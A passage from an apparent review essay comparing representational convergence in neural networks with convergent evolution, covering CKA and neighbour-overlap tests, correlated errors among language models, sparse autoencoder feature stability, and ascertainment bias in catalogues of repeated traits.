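In October 2026, Shi and colleagues argued that the studies reach different conclusions partly because they use tests of different strength. In *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026), one test is stronger than another if every pair of networks that passes the first also passes the second. For exact agreement, the main tests are, from strongest to weakest:

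| What the networks must share | Where it appears |
|---|---|
| All distances | The convergence that Huh and colleagues proposed |
| All distances, apart from overall scale | A CKA score of 1 |
| The order of all distances, from shortest to longest | A weaker global test |
| The spanning tree | You and colleagues |
| Each input's *k* nearest neighbours | Evidence from Huh and colleagues, Gröger and colleagues and Koepke and colleagues |

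Neither of the last two tests is stronger than the other, because two networks can have the same spanning tree but different neighbours, or the reverse. The Platonic hypothesis is therefore a claim about the strongest test, but the evidence for it comes from one of the weakest.

Shi and colleagues then re-examined the three later studies. They measured neighbour overlap on collections of 256 to 16,384 images. At *k* = 10, the median overlap between vision and language models fell by about 91% as the collections grew, from 0.091 to 0.0085, while the overlap expected by chance would have fallen by more than 98%. When *k* was a fixed share of the collection, the results for *k* = 10 and *k* = 100 were within 4% of each other. They conclude that overlap collapsed in the larger collections at least partly because similarity was tested at a finer scale. This is correct, but it does not rescue the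 Platonic hypothesis, because networks with the same representation would agree at every scale.

Their analysis of spanning trees is more damaging. When all distances are different, a spanning tree must contain the link from each input to its nearest neighbour. In 136 pairs of vision and language models, these links made up about 88% of those the two trees shared. In the eight-input example, networks A and B share five of their seven links despite a CKA of only 0.02, and four of those five join nearest neighbours. Tree overlap is therefore mostly another measure of neighbour overlap, which explains why the two were so closely correlated. The remaining links matched more often than chance in nearly all pairs, but Shi and colleagues could not establish that this agreement grew with model size.

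### The lost trend in CKA

Shi and colleagues also found that the calibration method could have removed the trend in CKA. The chance level is highest in layers whose activity varies in many independent directions. When researchers calibrate the best score across all pairs of layers, the layers with high chance levels largely determine the threshold, even if the best real match is between other layers.

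Suppose a small model's best score is 0.5 with a threshold of 0.3, and a larger model's is 0.6 with a threshold of 0.5. Their calibrated scores are about 0.29 and 0.20, so calibration reverses their order.

Shi and colleagues looked for this effect in four families of language models. They measured each trend as the rank correlation between model size and CKA, averaged over vision models:

| Family | Trend in raw CKA | Trend after calibration |
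|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

The trend disappeared, weakened or reversed in the families where the threshold rose at least as fast as the raw score. It persisted in Pythia, where the raw score rose faster. When the team calibrated scores from a fixed middle or final layer, the trend kept its direction in all four families. Gröger and colleagues' result therefore does not rule out global convergence.

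It is not evidence for global convergence either. The team tested only three sizes of LLaMA-1 and three of OpenLLaMA. Three models can be ranked in only six ways, so any trend within either family has at least a one-in-six probability of arising by chance. The team also predicted that calibration would weaken the trend in Pythia. It did not, although their theory can explain the result afterwards.

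The trends also depend on how researchers prepare the data. Huh and colleagues capped unusually large activations before scaling each response to the same length. When Shi and colleagues skipped the capping, the BLOOMZ trend in the middle layers reversed, from 0.70 to −1.00 for CKA and from 0.84 to −0.92 for neighbour overlap. The neighbour-overlap trend had remained after every calibration, so its reversal is a reason for caution about even the best-supported trend.

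### How much vision and language models share

Short captions could explain some of the disagreement, because they leave out most of what is in an image. To test this, Koepke and colleagues paired photographs from 1,000 categories with generated captions of up to 500 words. Longer captions increased the agreement between vision and language models, but only up to 100 to 250 words.

CKA between vision and language models was 83% to 92% of its value for pairs of vision models. A stricter measure, the rank correlation between the two models' distances for all pairs of images, was only 51% to 58% of its value for vision pairs. Koepke and colleagues conclude that vision and language models share broad categories but differ in the details. Some of their figures fit this less well, because agreement relative to vision models was about as high within categories as between them. On the stricter measure,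 agreement about the categories' average positions was about 84% of that between the least similar vision models, and agreement within categories was 77% to 85% of the level for vision models.

Vision and language models differ in the order of their distances as well as the sizes. Shi and colleagues tested this by fitting one model's squared distances to the other's, first with a straight line and then with any increasing curve. If the models agreed on the order and one merely stretched the longer distances, the curve would have removed the mismatch left by the line. It typically explained about 0.1% more of the mismatch, or less.

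The best-supported finding is that vision and language models group inputs into broad neighbourhoods that are much more similar than chance would predict. In the model families tested so far, the representations of more capable language models have usually been more similar to those of vision models, though the trend depends on how capability is measured and how the data are prepared. Nobody has shown that the two kinds of model are converging on the same distances between inputs, or even on the same close neighbours.

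At most, the similarity would therefore suggest that learning about the world requires a network to keep members of the same broad group, such as animals or vehicles, close together. Networks A and C in the example both do that, although no input has the same nearest neighbour in both.

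## Whether trained networks are independent repetitions

Similar representations in two networks are evidence of what a task requires only if the similarity did not come from something else the networks share. They may share training data, an objective, an architecture, and even the weights or outputs of an earlier network. But machine-learning researchers can change these factors one at a time and retrain the networks, which biologists studying bats and whales cannot do.

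### What networks share before training finishes

Many language models learn from the same text. Li, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Causes of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models*, note that GPT, Jamba, Llama, PaLM and Phi all learned from parts of Common Crawl, a huge collection of web pages. Developers also reuse published architectures and optimizers, the procedures that adjust a network's weights. Each shared factor has a rough counterpart in biology:

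| Shared factor | Nearest biological counterpart | Where the comparison breaks down |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Environment | Two networks can learn from exactly the same examples, most of which people made or chose |
| Data filtering | The part of the environment an animal's senses detect | Developers choose the filter, often by its effect on test scores |
| Objective | Selection pressure | Developers write the objective down and can keep it fixed |
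| Architecture and optimizer | Developmental machinery | Unrelated teams can copy them, and any team can replace them |
| Weights of an earlier network | Descent | The new network starts with what the old one learned, not just with instructions for growing |
| Outputs of an earlier network | Genes passed between species | The new network can copy behaviour without copying any parts |

A network's task is hard to separate from its data, which may already contain the structure the network learns. People who write captions distinguish animals from vehicles, so a language model could learn that grouping from the captions. Similarly, the networks trained to navigate could have learned the spacing built into their targets.

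Filtering can matter as much as the source of the data. *DINOv3* (2025), a paper on a family of vision models from Meta, compares networks trained on raw web images with networks trained on images selected by clustering. Clustering raised accuracy from 70.1% to 81.3% on a test of identifying species, but only from 84.8% to 85.4% on a standard test of everyday objects. Two developers who use the same filter could therefore make their networks more similar even if they have no images in common. However, this comparison did not measure similarity between networks.

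### Different data, labels and seeds

Li and colleagues tested the effects of shared data and shared tasks separately. To vary the data, they split each class of a dataset between two networks so that the networks shared anywhere from none to all of their examples. They trained image classifiers, small language models and networks that compress and reconstruct images, using ten random seeds for each image experiment. In nearly all cases, networks that shared more examples had more similar representations.

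Even the networks that shared no training examples drew them from the same collection of photographs, with the same classes. They were like two populations of stickleback in separate but very similar lakes. A stronger test would use photographs that different people collected in different places for different reasons.

Li and colleagues also varied the task alone. They made images that each combined a shape, a digit and a colour, trained two networks on the same images, and varied how much their tasks overlapped. With the least overlap, one network learned to name the shape and the other the digit. With more overlap, each learned two attributes, one of them shared. With complete overlap, both learned all three. The networks' similarity again rose with overlap and was highest when they shared both data and tasks.

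This design does not fully isolate the effect of the shared task, because the networks with the least overlap had to distinguish only 8 or 10 classes, while those with the most had 800. A network with 800 classes has to retain more about each image, which could make its representation more like another network's. It probably also uses more independent directions of activity, which raises the chance level of CKA, the study's main measure. A fairer comparison would keep the number of classes fixed.

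*Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) reports that the training objective is crucial to whether networks that are similar on one set of images are also similar on another. A similarity found on a single set of images may therefore not hold for others.

Some networks, at the other extreme, differ only in their random seed. When Shi and colleagues enlarged their collection of images and captions, each doubling reduced the neighbour overlap between a typical vision model and a language model by about a third. The overlap fell by about 14% for two vision models and by less than 1% for two copies of the language model Pythia trained from different seeds. Networks that shared more therefore agreed on finer details, although the comparison included only four pairs of Pythia models.

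Different seeds can also make networks look less similar than they are. Networks often use the same units for several features, and two runs may combine those features differently. *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment* (2025) compares image networks that differ only in their random starts. When the researchers used a second kind of network to separate the features, the measured similarity between the deep layers increased.

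### Shared mistakes

A teacher who suspects two students of copying compares their wrong answers, because their right answers would match anyway. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) applied the same reasoning to multiple-choice tests in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. Among 71 language models on one leaderboard, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random among the wrong answers. Among 349 models on another leaderboard, where most questions had ten options, the figures were 42.3% and 12.7%.

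Random choice is too weak a null model, however, because some wrong answers would tempt almost anyone. Suppose 75% of wrong answers to each question go to one tempting option and 12.5% to each of two others. Two models that err independently would agree with probability 0.75² + 0.125² + 0.125², or about 59%. Tempting options alone could therefore produce nearly all of the 60% agreement. People's wrong answers to the same questions would be a better baseline.

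Differences between pairs of models are more informative, because every pair answered the same questions. On the larger leaderboard, two models agreed about 7 percentage points more often if they came from the same company and 8 points more often if they had the same base architecture. More accurate models also agreed more often when they were wrong, even after Kim and colleagues controlled for company and architecture.

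Kim and colleagues suggest that newer models may be converging. But accurate models fail mostly on the hardest questions, which may have the most tempting wrong answers, so they might choose the same wrong answers even without converging. The answer key may also be wrong on some of those questions, in which case two good models would agree because both were right.

Models may also share a common ancestor, which outsiders often cannot check because developers do not disclose how they built them. Kim and colleagues found two models from different companies that gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong, and knew of no public connection between them. A match this close is more likely to come from a common origin or an error in the records than from convergence.

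*LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (Bradley, 2024) uses correlated errors to build a taxonomy of language models. Such a taxonomy cannot by itself distinguish descent from convergence. A family tree built from prestin has the same problem, since it places dolphins among the bats.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) also found strong agreement, with models that failed a question choosing the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. If 15 models erred independently and each was right only 70% of the time, their majority would be right about 95% of the time. The 15 models therefore count as far fewer than 15 independent opinions about the law.

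### The same output from different representations

If a task allowed only one representation, shared data would matter less, because any network that mastered the task would end up with that representation. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, proved that even very simple networks have many options. Their networks multiply an input **x** by one set of weights to get the hidden representation, then multiply that by a second set to get the output:

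output = **W**₂**W**₁**x**

For any invertible matrix **Q**, we can replace **W**₁ with **QW**₁ and **W**₂ with **W**₂**Q**⁻¹. The two changes cancel, so the output stays the same while the hidden representation changes.

Suppose two hidden units respond to inputs A, B and C with activities (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 2), so A's nearest neighbour is B. If we multiply the first unit's incoming weights by 4 and divide its outgoing weights by 4, B's activities become (4, 0). A's nearest neighbour is now C, but every output is unchanged.

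Braun and colleagues used this freedom to arrange a network's hidden representations in the shape of an elephant. They also altered a nonlinear network that recognised handwritten digits so that its hidden responses formed a picture of two elephants, while the labels it gave to the training images stayed the same.

They then asked why real networks so often have less arbitrary representations. In the simple networks, neither good performance on new data nor resistance to noisy inputs requires a particular representation. Resistance to noise in the weights does. With suitably scaled noise, the extra error it causes depends on

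sum of squared hidden activities + sum of squared outgoing weights

If both sums for a hidden unit are 1, their total is 2. Multiplying the unit's activity by 4 and dividing its outgoing weights by 4 raises the total to 16 + 1/16, about eight times as large. All solutions with the lowest total have the same table of similarities between inputs.

Braun and colleagues suggest that brains and artificial networks may share representations because both favour solutions that tolerate noisy connections. If so, the similarity depends on the need to tolerate noise as well as on the task, much as extra demands narrowed the range of working lobster circuits. Their proof covers only two-layer linear networks, but in the digit network, several altered versions with the same output lost accuracy faster than the original when the researchers added noise to the weights.

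Networks that perform better need not be more alike either. *Signal-to-Noise Ratio and Sample Size Govern Representational Alignment in Neural Networks* (2026) describes groups of networks that perform equally well but differ in how similar their members are. In some cases, the networks in the better-performing group were less alike.

### How often two runs agree

Shi and colleagues treat agreement between separately trained networks as a probability. They first specify a learning condition for each network, which consists of the data distribution, the number of training examples, the type of model, the objective and the training procedure. They also choose a test *Q*, such as having the same nearest neighbours. For conditions *r*₁ and *r*₂,

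*p*(*Q*) = probability that a network trained under *r*₁ and another trained separately under *r*₂ pass *Q* together

Agreement counts as reliable if this probability is above a chosen level. In their experiments, the 95% lower bound on the probability had to exceed 90%. By the formula in the first section, that requires at least 29 separate pairs, all of which agree.

They applied this definition to a linear autoencoder, which compresses its input with one set of weights and reconstructs it with another. As in Braun and colleagues' networks, larger weights in the first set can compensate for smaller weights in the second. In the simplest case, with one encoding weight *e* and one decoding weight *w*, the error depends only on the product *ew*. Its slope is therefore *gw* with respect to *e* and *ge* with respect to *w*, for some number *g*. If training moves each weight directly against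 its slope, then

d(*e*² − *w*²)/d*t* = −2*egw* + 2*wge* = 0

Training never changes *e*² − *w*², so the random starting weights determine its value. In a larger network, this imbalance can differ between hidden units, which changes the relative distances between inputs, and more data cannot remove these differences.

The experiments confirmed this. With ordinary training, none of 48 pairs of autoencoders passed the tests of neighbours, distances or CKA at any finite sample size. With weight decay, which continually shrinks the weights, networks agreed reliably from 4,096 examples upwards. At those sample sizes, networks from every training procedure passed a weaker test, which required only that both networks retain the same directions of variation in the data.

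A second model compared two contrastive objectives, which train a network to recognise observations that occur together. If a network trained with the first objective puts two inputs at a squared distance *D*, theory predicts that a network trained with the second puts them at

2(1 − e^(−*D*/(2*t*)))

where *t* is a setting of the first objective. When *t* is 0.5, squared distances of 1 and 2 become about 1.26 and 1.73, so their order stays the same but their proportions change.

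With up to 268 million examples, none of 96 pairs ranked all the distances among eight inputs in the same order. With 17 billion examples, 94 pairs did. With about a trillion, every pair still failed the test of proportional distances, as predicted.

Several predictions failed when Shi and colleagues trained more realistic networks on small images:

| Training | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|
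| Two contrastive objectives, 500,000 images | The networks share neighbours, and one smooth curve relates their distances | All 64 pairs disagreed on neighbours, and the best curve removed only about 15% of the mismatch left by a straight line |
| No weight decay, 250,000 images | Agreement on neighbours is unreliable | All 96 pairs agreed |
| Small starting weights with a common optimizer, 250,000 images | Agreement is reliable | Agreement fell short of that with weight decay |

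The last two rows concern only the final, linear part of each network. There, weight decay worked as expected, and all 96 pairs trained on 250,000 images agreed on both neighbours and distances. So the training procedure also matters in realistic networks, but these simple models do not yet predict its effects well. The failure with two objectives matters particularly for claims of convergence, because those networks disagreed even on neighbours, the relation with the best support in existing models.

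### Comparing networks with brains

A network and a brain share much less machinery than two networks do. They are made of different materials, and brains develop under the control of genes, which networks lack. If a network and a brain still respond to images in similar ways, shared machinery is a less likely explanation.

For *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models* (2025), Raugel, Szafraniec and colleagues trained eight versions of DINOv3 from scratch to separate the effects of size, training and images. They used brain scans of eight people and magnetic recordings of four others, all of whom had looked at thousands of photographs. For each network, they fitted a linear map from its responses to the brain's, then measured how well the map's predictions correlated with brain responses to photographs left out of the fitting.

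In the largest network, the average correlation across the brain scans rose from 0.03 before training to 0.09 afterwards, when it reached 0.45 at the best location. About a third of the final average was present before training. Size had a smaller effect than training, with final scores ranging from 0.096 for a network with 21 million weights to 0.107 for one with 1.1 billion. Predictions for early visual areas improved sooner in training than those for areas at the front of the brain.

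Three of the networks differed only in their training images. One was trained on 10 million everyday photographs, one on 10 million satellite pictures, and one on 10 million microscope pictures of cells. All three became more brain-like during training, so some of the similarity does not depend on training with the kinds of images people usually see. But the network trained on everyday photographs had the highest similarity scores, including for the primary visual cortex.

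The test may have favoured that network, because the people in the scanner viewed everyday scenes. Showing them satellite and microscope pictures too would help separate the effect of a network's training from that of the experimenters' choice of images. Raugel and colleagues also acknowledge that all eight networks belong to one family, whose layers form a hierarchy by design.

Networks and brains share causes outside the laboratory too. The everyday photographs came partly from Instagram and street views, so people had chosen what to photograph and how to frame it. Language models are even less independent of brains because they learn from text that people wrote.

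The linear map is another source of uncertainty. In simulations by Braun and colleagues, how well one network's responses predicted another's depended mainly on how much irrelevant information the first retained, and much less on whether the two did the same task.

Fitting models to the same data can also make them more similar. *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation* (2025) compares vision models before and after fitting them to people's judgements of which objects are alike. The correlation between two models' tables of distances was typically 0.2 to 0.5 before fitting and much higher afterwards, because fitting had pulled the models towards the same arrangement.

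### Overlapping causes and repeatable runs

Existing networks are usually weaker evidence than distantly related lineages because they share so many causes. Repeating one training procedure does not solve this. If 96 out of 96 independent pairs agree, the lower bound on the probability of agreement is about 97%, but that bound applies only to networks trained under the same conditions.

Networks can become stronger evidence when researchers deliberately vary those conditions. Powell and Mariscal write that the most straightforward test of Gould's thesis would be to observe many independent histories of life with different starting conditions, but we have only one. Researchers can run this kind of test on networks by training several under each of many conditions and measuring how much more often outcomes match within a condition than between conditions. This would let them estimate the correlation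 between outcomes, which biologists can rarely do.

They can also find out which shared cause matters. The survey of more than 11,000 navigation networks showed that grid-like units depended on the training target, which recordings from rats could not have shown. Li and colleagues' experiments with overlapping data and labels work in the same way, though with small networks. Repeating them with the largest models would be very expensive, and small networks may not behave as large ones do. Powell and Mariscal have a similar reservation about evolution experiments with microbes, whose results may not generalise to changes in complex organisms over millions of years.

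Even a perfect set of training experiments would cover only the solutions that training can reach. Natural selection changes bodies and brains through mutations over generations, while most training adjusts all of a network's weights together in the direction that reduces its error. One process could find a structure that the other almost never reaches. Agreement between networks and brains is useful, despite its problems, because it involves both processes. To reduce the number of causes that networks and brains share, researchers could train a network on video from cameras worn by animals, without human labels or captions, and compare it with the brains of the same species.

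## What lists of recurring structures leave out

Researchers notice when a structure evolves twice, but they often don't record lineages that did the same task differently. Statisticians call the error from this uneven recording ascertainment bias. It affects catalogues of convergent evolution and lists of features that recur across neural networks, and it can make a task seem to allow fewer solutions than it does. Extinction can have the opposite effect by hiding cases in which a structure evolved again.

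### What the catalogues count

The best-known catalogues are Conway Morris's book *Life's Solution* (2003), his *Map of Life* website and George McGhee's book *Convergent Evolution* (2011). They collect examples that other biologists have published. Powell and Mariscal note that some biologists compiled such collections to refute Gould, and object that the collections pool cases with very different causes. Speed and Arbuckle praise McGhee's book as systematic but call its approach "example-driven". They describe the literature as "strongly biased towards reporting demonstrations of convergence".

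A typical entry in these catalogues consists of a trait and the lineages that evolved it separately, so a trait needs at least two origins to be included. The number of origins shows how common a solution is only if we also know how many lineages faced the same problem. The catalogues don't systematically count the lineages that faced it but evolved something else, or nothing.

Four lineages of chitons evolved vision, as described in the section on eyes. Two evolved shell eyes and two evolved eyespots, while most chitons evolved neither. A catalogue could correctly list each structure as a convergence with two origins. Its readers would see two examples of evolution repeating itself, but they would miss the even split between solutions and the many chitons that have neither.

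### Perfect matches by chance

Suppose there are 1,000 tasks, each with four equally good solutions, and three unrelated lineages take up each task. Each lineage evolves one of the four solutions at random. For any one task, the chance that all three evolve the same solution is 4 × (1/4)³, or 1/16.

| Outcome for the three lineages | Probability | Expected number of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| All three evolve the same solution | 1/16 | 62.5 |
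| Two evolve the same solution | 9/16 | 562.5 |
| All three evolve different solutions | 6/16 | 375 |

None of the 1,000 tasks forces its solution, yet a catalogue of traits that evolved at least twice would have 625 entries. A catalogue limited to cases of perfect agreement would still have about 62.

Selective publication makes the pattern look stronger than it is. If about 62 of 1,000 cases were perfect matches, and biologists published all of those but only one in ten of the others, the literature would contain about 62 perfect matches and 94 other cases. Perfect matches would make up about 40% of published cases, although their true share is about 6%.

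Comparing more lineages helps only if someone also records the ones that evolved a different solution. With ten lineages per task and four possible solutions, at least three lineages must share a solution, so every task would qualify for the catalogue. All ten would agree by chance in only one task in 262,144, so such agreement is strong evidence against random choice. The fact that a trait evolved three times is not evidence against random choice unless we also know how many lineages could have evolved it.

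The four solutions might also be equally good but not equally easy to evolve. If inherited development gave one of them a 70% chance of evolving and the others 10% each, all three lineages would evolve the same solution in about 35% of tasks. Even a complete survey could then find a lot of convergence without any task requiring a particular structure.

Speed and Arbuckle suggest dividing the number of convergences in a group by its number of species, its age or the largest number of convergences possible, so that counts from different groups can be compared. But the number of species is a poor substitute for the number of lineages that took up the task, because in a group of 400 species, for example, plant-eating may have begun only three times.

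### Innovations that seem to have evolved once

A list of repeated structures also leaves out traits that evolved only once. Vermeij (2006), in *Historical contingency and the purported uniqueness of evolutionary innovations*, compared 23 innovations that biologists had considered unique with 55 that had evolved repeatedly. According to Live Science, the supposedly unique ones included the genetic code, sex, feathers, turtle shells and human language, while the repeated ones included eyes, ears, multicellular bodies and venom injection.

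The supposedly unique innovations were generally older than the repeated ones. If innovations recurred at a steady rate, we would expect the unique ones to be younger, because an older innovation has had more time to recur. Either early evolution was less repeatable, or something has prevented or hidden the repeats.

Vermeij argues that much of the evidence has disappeared. For three repeated innovations in molluscs, between 28% and 71% of the origins occurred in groups of five or fewer species. Groups that small in the distant past would probably have left no fossils that anyone could find.

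To see how large this effect could be, suppose each innovation evolved three times, and the record has lost every origin in a small group but kept all the others. If 28% of origins are in small groups, about 17% of the innovations that left any trace would appear to have evolved only once. That share rises to about 68% if 71% of origins are in small groups. The calculation assumes the three origins are independent, and the mollusc figures may not apply to other groups or to the earliest life.

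A successful structure can also keep similar ones from evolving later. *Life, the Remake*, UC Davis' account of Vermeij's paper, explains that early organisms readily swapped genes, so any rival to the established genetic code would have struggled to spread. As with opsins, the lack of a second origin is therefore only weak evidence that the first was unlikely.

*Priority effects inhibit the repeated evolution of phototrophy* makes a similar argument about the ability to live on energy from light, which evolved twice early in the history of life, once using chlorophyll and once using retinal. The paper argues that organisms with these two systems then occupied the available ways of life and outcompeted any newcomers. The success of earlier lineages changed the chances of later ones, so the later lineages were not independent trials.

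Biologists have often interpreted unique events as improbable, according to *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*. The hard-steps model proposes that intelligent life depended on several very unlikely events, with candidates including the origins of complex cells and animals. If each seems to have happened only once because fossils of other instances were lost or established competitors prevented them, its uniqueness is little evidence that it was unlikely. Neither explanation shows that these events were likely, since an improbable event would also appear only once.

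The way biologists build family trees can also hide repeated evolution. Speed and Arbuckle point out that many older measures of convergence used trees chosen to require as few evolutionary changes as possible. These trees tend to group similar species together as close relatives, so a trait that evolved twice can look as if it evolved once. Trees built from other evidence, such as DNA, reduce this problem.

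### New traits in molluscs

In 2026 Vermeij and Tracy Thomson published a count of new traits across the whole history of molluscs. According to UC Davis' *Evolution of New Physical Traits in Mollusks Has Declined*, they identified 96, including coiled shells and the radula, a feeding structure with tiny teeth. Of these, 46 appeared in the first 96 million years and 50 in the following 444 million. The rate fell from about one every 2 million years to one every 9 million, and Vermeij concludes that evolution became more predictable.

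The university calls the traits unique, but Vermeij says they include the first occurrences of traits that later evolved again. If the number of possible traits is limited, first occurrences must become rarer over time. Suppose 99 traits were possible, and each trait that had not yet appeared had a 0.65% chance of appearing in any million years. About 46 would appear in the first 96 million years and 50 in the remaining time, as in the real count.

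This shows that the rate could have fallen even if nothing about evolution had changed. It does not show that there were 99 possible traits, because a model with two adjustable numbers can fit any two totals that show a decline. The researchers also found smaller peaks in new traits after mass extinctions, which we would not expect if the chance were steady. These peaks would make sense if established species usually keep new forms from succeeding, since a mass extinction removes many of those species.

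### Weighing one-offs against repeats

In *The evolutionary contingency thesis and evolutionary idiosyncrasies* (2019), the philosopher William Wong defines an evolutionary idiosyncrasy as a form that evolved only once within a chosen range of circumstances, and he treats such forms as evidence in their own right. His examples come from Losos's book *Improbable Destinies* (2017) and include the platypus and the alula, a Hawaiian plant that looks like a cabbage on a stick.

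Wong gives four explanations for such forms, and more than one can apply. The environment may have been unique, selection may have been weak or inconsistent, the problem may have had several equally good solutions, or a chance event such as a migration may have sent one lineage down a different path. All four count against the view that evolution reliably repeats itself, but only the explanation that there were several equally good solutions would directly refute the claim that tasks force particular structures.

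He proposes comparing the numbers of one-offs and repeats using likelihoods. If each form has a probability *q* of evolving more than once, the likelihood of a particular sequence of *R* repeated forms and *U* unique ones is

*q*ᴿ(1 − *q*)ᵁ

With Vermeij's 55 repeated and 23 unique innovations, a *q* of 0.8 makes the data about 120 times as likely as a *q* of 0.5 does. But if the list had missed just ten unique innovations, the data would favour a *q* of 0.5 by about 80 to 1. The method is reasonable, but Vermeij's innovations were not a random sample, so a few omissions could reverse the result. Any repeats missed because they went extinct would shift it back towards a higher *q*.

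### Recurring neurons in GPT-2

Interpretability researchers, who study how neural networks work internally, have also made lists of recurring structures. In 2020 Chris Olah and colleagues made what they called three speculative claims about neural networks. The first was that a network's basic units are features, which are directions in its activity that correspond to properties of the input. The second was that features connect to form circuits. The third, universality, was that similar features and circuits form in many different networks. For example, researchers had found curve detectors in several vision models.

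As in biology, a list of recurring features does not show what share of features recur. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, measured that share for individual neurons across five versions of the language model GPT-2 medium, trained on the same data from different random seeds. They chose similar models because larger differences would probably reduce the overlap.

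The team recorded every neuron's activity over 100 million tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each neuron in one model, they found the neuron in each of the other models whose activity correlated with it most strongly. Picking the best match from tens of thousands of candidates raises the correlation even if nothing corresponds, so they subtracted a baseline:

excess = average of (highest correlation with a real neuron − highest correlation with a random mixture of neurons)

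Gurnee and colleagues called a neuron universal if its excess correlation was above 0.5. Only 1,253 of 98,304 neurons (about 1.3%) qualified. The share was similar in Pythia-160M and 4.16% in the smaller version of GPT-2. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that no principle determines the threshold, and a lower one would count more neurons as universal.

Universal neurons usually had clear interpretations. One responded when the previous token contained a comma, and another responded to medical text. Researchers are more likely to list neurons they can understand, which creates ascertainment bias. Suppose that 90% of universal neurons and 5% of other neurons are easy to interpret. If 1.3% of all neurons are universal, universal neurons would make up about 19% of a list of interpretable neurons.

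A small share of neurons can still account for much of the effect on a model's predictions. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) reports that switching off universal neurons changed the models' predictions, while switching off the others had little effect. A fair measure of recurrence might therefore weight neurons by their effect as well as count them. Individual neurons may also be the wrong unit, because a network can spread one feature across many of them.

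### Features from sparse autoencoders

Researchers look for such features by training a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, on the activity of the first. It learns a large dictionary of features and represents each pattern of activity as a combination of a few of them. If the features are real parts of the original network, training the autoencoder again should recover them.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this by changing only the autoencoder's random seed. They paired the features from two runs one to one and counted a pair as shared if the cosine similarity was at least 0.7 both for the weights that detect the feature and for those that reconstruct it.

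Different runs shared 42% of the features in a dictionary of about 33,000 from Pythia-160M, but only 30% in a dictionary of about 131,000 from the larger Llama 3 8B. In nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of an autoencoder's features appeared in none of the other eight.

Every comparison used the same language model, so these figures do not measure universality across language models. If two anatomists dissected the same animal and listed different organs, their disagreement would cast doubt on the lists, but it would not show that animals differ.

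A strict matching rule can also hide agreement. Suppose one autoencoder describes a three-dimensional region of activity using the axes (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and another uses (2/3, 2/3, −1/3), (2/3, −1/3, 2/3) and (−1/3, 2/3, 2/3). The highest cosine between an axis in one set and an axis in the other is 0.67, so none match, although both sets span the same region.

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2. About 52% of features reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% reappeared in 5% or fewer. The unstable features tended to be rare and to respond to superficial patterns such as fragments of words. But as a group they occupied much the same region of activity in every run, which suggests that the autoencoders often divided that region differently.

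The type of autoencoder also affects how many features are stable. With an older, simpler design, 76% to 81% of features were stable and fewer than 1% were unstable, but the autoencoder reconstructed the original activity less accurately.

Gerasimov and colleagues also trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights. Few features were stable, yet automatically generated explanations of the features could still score highly. A plausible description is therefore poor evidence that a feature is real, and a list of well-described features needs a random-weight model as a control.

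In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (October 2026), Peng, Kleinberg and Garg argued that networks do have a fixed set of basic features. In their theory, a small dictionary captures the most common ones, and larger dictionaries add rarer ones. They tested this on two models that convert text into lists of numbers. In dictionaries of roughly 4,000 features, about 70% had matches in every larger dictionary, up to about 131,000 features. Dictionaries trained on different collections of text shared 26% to 59% of their features.

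This is good evidence that common features are more stable than the earlier results suggested. But 70% of 4,096 is about 2,870 features, or about 2% of the largest dictionary. The larger dictionaries probably contain other stable features, so the stable share is probably higher than 2%. Agreement between seeds also fell from 91.8% to 54.5% as the dictionaries grew, so a figure for the share of features that recur means little without the dictionary's size.

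| Study | What varied between runs | What counted as recurring | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gurnee and colleagues | Seed of the language model | Excess correlation above 0.5 | 1.3% to 4.2% of neurons |
| Paulo and Belrose | Seed of the autoencoder | One-to-one match with a cosine of at least 0.7 | 30% to 42% of features |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | Seed of the autoencoder | Cosine of at least 0.7 in at least 95% of other runs | 52% of features in the main experiment |
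| Peng and colleagues | Size of the autoencoder | A match in every larger dictionary | About 70% of features in a small dictionary |

In the table, only Gurnee and colleagues compared separately trained language models, so only their figure directly measures recurrence across networks. *SharedSAE* (2026) also compares different language models, using a single dictionary of features for four of them. It lists rare features whose 15 strongest responses occurred at exactly the same places in the text in all four models. *SharedSAE* selected these examples because they matched, so they show that some rare features recur, but not how many.

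### What a fair survey would fix in advance

A fair survey would start with tasks, not with structures already known to recur. Researchers could draw tasks at random from a list of diets, habitats or ways of moving, and then look for every lineage that took up each one. They would have to settle four things before examining the structures:

| To decide in advance | For animals | For networks |
|---|---|---|
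| The task | What an animal must do, and how well | The test and the pass mark |
| The eligible cases | Every separate lineage that took up the task | Every combination of design, data, objective and seed |
| The matching rule | How similar two structures must be, and how much similarity chance would produce | The measure, its threshold and a control such as an untrained network |
| The reporting | Every lineage, including those with missing evidence | Every run, including those without the structure |

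In animal studies, researchers should build the family tree without using the trait in question, and the people who judge similarity should not know which lineages share a task. Researchers should also estimate how likely an extinct lineage would be to leave evidence. With neural networks, they can avoid missing evidence by saving every run and publishing the failures.

Suppose researchers used a survey of this kind to test whether plant-eating fish need long guts, and found 50 lineages that had separately switched to eating plants. If 36 had long guts, 4 had short ones and nobody had measured the other 10, the true share with long guts would be between 72% and 92%. If the four with short guts lived on plants as successfully as the others, long guts would not be necessary. A catalogue of convergences would record only that long guts had evolved 36 times.

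## The level at which two structures count as the same

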